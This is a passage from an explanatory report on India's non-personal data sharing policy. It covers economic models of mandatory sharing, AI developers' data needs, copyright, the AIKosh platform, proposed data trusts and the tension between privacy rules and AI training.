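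Dadwal and Narula also worried about collusion. Companies that can see one another's prices and customers may compete less even without agreeing to. The committee had promised to keep competitively sensitive information out of the scheme, and the lawyers replied that the remaining data would have little value. That seems too strong, because last year's ride totals by neighbourhood could help a new company decide where to start without revealing what its competitors charge today.

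Burman's other main objection was about property. He rejected the committee's view that ownership fully applies only to physical assets, and compared mandatory sharing to expropriation, which he said discourages innovation. A company that shares its data keeps the original but loses exclusive use of it, which may have been why it collected the data.

Start-up founders raised similar worries with Parminder Jeet Singh, the committee member from IT for Change, on 23 January 2021. *Questions about Non-Personal Data framework* (Bawa, 2021) summarises the session. Venkata Pingali, whose company Scribble Data prepares data for machine learning, expected that companies would have to hire people to track their datasets, and he saw no benefit to them. Singh replied that policy-makers would maximise the digital industry's interests when implementing the plan, but he gave no specifics.

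He was more reassuring about metadata, which he compared to the business outline that a listed company publishes. Another founder wanted the threshold to cover only very large companies, and Singh agreed that this still had to be resolved. The issue mattered because Burman had predicted that companies would stay small to avoid the rules, as Indian manufacturers had done under earlier regulation.

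### When would a company stop collecting data?

Suppose a delivery company is deciding whether to fit its vans with sensors that map potholes. The sensors would cost ₹10 crore (a crore is ten million). The map would earn the company ₹15 crore if no competitor had it, but only ₹8 crore if they all did.

| Rule (amounts in ₹ crore) | Earnings from the map | Fee received | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
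| Exclusive use | 15 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Free mandatory sharing | 8 | 0 | 10 | −2 |
| Mandatory sharing for a fee | 8 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

If the company expects to have to share the map for free, it won't buy the sensors, and the map won't be made. A fee of ₹3 crore, or any fee above ₹2 crore, would restore its incentive to buy them. But competitors will pay only if the map is worth that much to them, and a regulator setting the fee would depend on cost figures that the company has good reason to inflate.

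Requiring a company to share its data for free after it has put the sensors on its vans could discourage other companies from buying sensors. A regulator might also be tempted to wait until then, because the company has already spent the money and will keep mapping anyway, so free sharing appears to do no damage.

The December report would not allow this fee, because a custodian could charge for processing data but not for collecting it. That probably matters little for ride-hailing records, since the company has to record each trip to bill for it and would collect the data anyway. The committee's limits on what a trustee could request might also protect some of the ₹15 crore. Burman's warning about innovation is therefore most persuasive for data that a company collects only because it expects to earn back the cost.

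Petropoulos and colleagues built a model of two platforms, a large one and a smaller competitor with much less data. Consumers differ in which platform suits them, sellers pay to join, and each platform uses data from its users to become more useful. If the gap in data is wide, most consumers use only the large platform. Sellers can't reach those consumers anywhere else, so the large platform charges sellers a monopoly price.

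When the large platform has to share its data, the smaller one improves and more consumers use both platforms. The large platform must then charge sellers less, and consumers and sellers both gain. If sharing were voluntary, the large platform would usually share too little, even if it could set the price, because it would lose more to a stronger competitor than that competitor would pay for the data.

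In this model, sharing reduces the large platform's investment in data, mostly because competition is tougher. Among sharing arrangements, free sharing gives the platform the strongest incentive to invest, presumably because it earns nothing from its competitor's success and has to stay ahead. Sharing still raises overall welfare if each additional piece of data is more valuable than the last. That is a demanding condition, since a company often learns less from its millionth trip record than from its thousandth.

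Andrew Rhodes, an economist at the Toulouse School of Economics, is more favourable to a fee. The school's *Should tech giants be forced to share data?* (2026) describes his model, developed with two co-authors, in which a company with many products, such as Google, competes with specialists that each sell one. Sharing leads the specialists to innovate more but also to charge more. The large company has less reason to collect data and may raise its prices. Consumers benefit only if the specialists are good at turning data into better products. If companies compete only on price, consumers are worse off.

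Rhodes argues that payment would help because a company that can sell its data has a reason to cut prices, attract users and collect more of it. Similar reasoning applies to the pothole example. Petropoulos and colleagues, however, find that free sharing encourages the most investment. The better policy may depend on whether a company collects data mainly to stay ahead of the competitor that receives it.

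Both models are theoretical, and both concern a company with a large data advantage. They provide much stronger support for requiring dominant platforms to share data than for the committee's plan, which would have covered any business above a threshold and put a trustee between the companies.

### What do AI developers need besides access?

A developer may have a dataset and still be unable to train a model on it. *Exploring a Regulatory Framework for Open Data in India* (2026), from the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation, gives the example of air pollution. Anyone can download real-time pollution readings from government portals, but the portals lack the common formats and APIs that would let a model analyse the data at scale. A right to demand these readings would not help, because the government already publishes them.

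Many models also need labels that identify what each example shows. To train a model to detect potholes, for instance, someone has to mark them in thousands of road photographs. The December report let companies keep the inferences they draw from their data, and a company could argue that its labels are inferences. A trustee might then receive the photographs without the labels. Aggregate data, such as daily ride totals, could help a model forecast demand in a neighbourhood, but not predict how long a particular trip will take.

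Documentation explains what each field means, how the data was collected and who is missing from it. Ride-hailing records leave out most people who don't own a smartphone, and a developer who overlooks this could build a bus-planning model that doesn't account for them. The committee's metadata directory would not have helped much, since Singh called its entries "very skeletal". Pingali wanted someone to vouch that a dataset was complete and reliable, and thought a trustee could do it, which may be the best reason for developers to want a trustee.

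For some Indian languages, there was no data to share. According to IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026), Amitabh Nag, who runs the government's language technology programme, BHASHINI, recalled on 3 December 2026 that it had sent people into the field to describe pictures aloud and translate the descriptions. BHASHINI relies on voluntary contributions, and state governments now run their own paid and unpaid campaigns, including one for Konkani in Goa. Mandatory sharing would therefore have done little for these languages.

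Besides access to data, developers need permission to train on it. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains that Indian copyright can protect an original selection or arrangement of data but not the underlying facts. Companies therefore rely heavily on contracts and secrecy to protect their datasets. India has no specific copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections.

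In July 2026, Judge Amit Bansal refused the news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI. He held that training on ANI's articles fell within an exception for private use, including research, according to Complete Music Update's *ChatGPT training was legal and covered by ‘private research’ copyright exception* (2026). The ruling is interim and concerns written news. It also doesn't require anyone to supply data, so a developer might be free to train on published articles but still have no way to get a company's trip records.

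Matthan had already argued that training is closer to learning than to copying. In *Learning not Copying*, a column from mid-2025, he compared an AI model to an art student who studies the masters to absorb their techniques. He wrote that a model keeps statistical patterns and does not store the works. That description of training is broadly right, but models sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them. He allowed that a model's output may infringe copyright in the title of a December 2025 column, *AI training is not copyright theft but AI output may be*.

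A week before that column, he had criticised a government proposal for a compulsory copyright licence. As IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) explains, the proposal rejected both a free exception for data mining and voluntary licensing. AI companies would pay a share of their global revenue to a central body, which would distribute it to creators. In *AI use of original work* (2025), Matthan called this a "reverse Robin Hood" scheme that would take wealth from the creators it was meant to protect. Takshashila (2026), an Indian policy institute, cites his warning that much of the money would end up in a "black box" from which most individual artists could not claim a share.

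Like the committee's plan, the copyright licence would override an owner's refusal. But Matthan objected to where the licence money would go, and he doesn't think training infringes copyright. His columns on copyright therefore don't show whether he would make a company hand over non-personal data.

### What has India done since the December report?

Indian law still does not require private companies to share their data with other businesses, users or the public, according to the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation. The government has focused on publishing its own data and inviting companies to add theirs.

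In May 2022, the IT ministry released a draft National Data Governance Framework Policy that focused on data held by government departments. It planned a collection of non-personal datasets for researchers and start-ups. Private companies could contribute anonymised data, but the draft did not impose the duty to share that the committee had proposed.

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology launched AIKosh, a national platform for AI datasets and models, on 6 March 2025. Two weeks later, a member of Parliament asked whether the government would sell non-personal data through it. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, said in the ministry's reply, *Monetisation of Non-Personal Data* (2025), that it would not. The platform then had just over 300 datasets, and the ministry was also bringing in contributors from outside government. Data owners could set their own terms of access.

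AIKosh has grown quickly since. In *Accessing AI Data*, Sachdeva reports that it had 5,500 datasets and 251 models at the end of December 2025, and 13,970 datasets and 329 models by 2 August 2026. By then it also had 26,951 registered users and 55,706 downloads. Anyone can download an open dataset, but a restricted one requires the contributor's approval, and a private one is available only to people the contributor admits.

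The downloads average only about four per dataset. Sachdeva notes that the ministry set no targets and that no data shows whether the material has been useful, and questions how well anyone checks its quality. There are some signs of use. For example, the start-up Sarvam AI has drawn on AIKosh to train models for Indian languages. The government allotted the platform about ₹200 crore over five years, less than 2% of the budget for its national AI programme and far less than the ₹4,563 crore allotted for computing capacity.

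The Competition Commission also favoured shared data in its AI market study of 6 October 2025, recommending high-quality data repositories for start-ups, better computing infrastructure and open-source tools. Mehra, Chhabra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Competition Quarterly Milestones*, an update from Matthan's firm, that the Commission's market studies are not binding. Separately, the government drafted a Digital Competition Bill in 2024 to impose rules on large digital companies in advance. In late 2025 it was still seeking an agency to study which companies the bill should cover.

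Data trusts came up again in July 2026. IANS's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026) reports that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was considering a pilot with industry, whose representatives had suggested the idea. Each trust would host datasets for one sector, such as health or transport, with set rules for using them. Such a trust would be closer to the July 2020 report's data pool than to a legal trust.

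Rhodes's model suggests that if small companies pool data in this way, a large competitor may cut its prices to attract their users, leaving the pool with less data. The members could end up worse off than before unless they already have a substantial share of the market.

The ministry still needs companies to cooperate. In August 2026 it held a workshop on AIKosh. News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission organises workshop on AIKosh to strengthen India’s AI-ready data ecosystem* (2026) describes the workshop as a step towards more engagement between data custodians and developers. On 31 October the ministry launched a handbook on using DEPA, India's consent-based system for moving personal data, to train AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026).

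iSPIRT's *Privacy in the Age of AI*, from a think tank that promotes DEPA, describes how such training could work with patients' records. Hospitals send encrypted records to a secure computing environment, which decrypts them only after checking that everyone has met the security and legal conditions. Software combines the records and trains the model, using differential privacy to limit the chance of re-identification. Only the model and a log of the process leave the environment. A hospital could therefore help a developer without handing over its records, but it would still have to want to.

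As of late 2026, companies contribute to AIKosh voluntarily, and the sector trusts are only a proposal. The government has not adopted the committee's proposed power to compel sharing, but it has kept the committee's economic aim. Mishra and Agarwal find that Indian policy still treats non-personal data mainly as a national economic resource for helping domestic companies.

### Do privacy rules keep useful data from AI?

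Matthan argued in a Mint column on 21 May 2025, *Our data privacy safeguards could also go against us*, that privacy rules could work against the public. In *Big Data Protection*, the version in the newsletter Ex Machina, he traces modern privacy law to principles that the United States set out in 1973. Storage and computing power were scarce then, so companies had to be selective about data anyway, and rules that made them collect less did society little harm.

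Matthan thinks that, because of AI, data protection rules now prevent more useful work than they used to. Years of fitness tracker readings might reveal someone's risk of disease, but the wearer probably never consented to that use. A hospital that deletes records once they have served their purpose also deletes the long histories that medical AI needs for comparison. The duty to collect only necessary data leaves less for training AI.

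Matthan would rely instead on anonymisation, privacy-enhancing technologies and data trusts. This is his clearest known endorsement of data trusts, but he mentions them only briefly, without explaining who would run them or whether companies would have to contribute. The technologies he names include federated learning, in which a model trains at each hospital and only the resulting model updates are sent back, and confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator.

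Matthan may exaggerate the problem with consent. With a system like DEPA, asking the wearer of a fitness tracker for consent again need not be difficult. But people who receive too many requests tend to approve them without reading them, which would support his complaint that notice and consent are losing their meaning.

Privacy specialists have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same facts. *In praise of little data* (2013), published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), argued that data minimisation should be given more weight because companies often don't know how they will use data when they collect it, which makes informed consent difficult. A hospital can't leak a record it has deleted. Federated learning keeps the record away from the developer, but the hospital still has to store it, perhaps for decades.

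Matthan's preferred safeguards also have weaknesses. Mishra and Agarwal warn that generative AI, which increases demand for anonymised data, is making it easier to re-identify the people in it. Khazanah Research Institute's *Data relationality* explains that data about some people can reveal things about others. A lender could train a model on a million borrowers' records in a secure environment that keeps those records private, then use the model to infer an illness that a new applicant never disclosed.

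IAPP's *Scraping public data in India* proposes a compromise for publicly available personal data. Start-ups and researchers would get temporary relief from some duties under India's 2023 data protection law, provided they kept the data secure and used it only for specified purposes. That would make it easier for small developers to get started but preserve purpose limitation, one of the rules Matthan thinks no longer suit AI.
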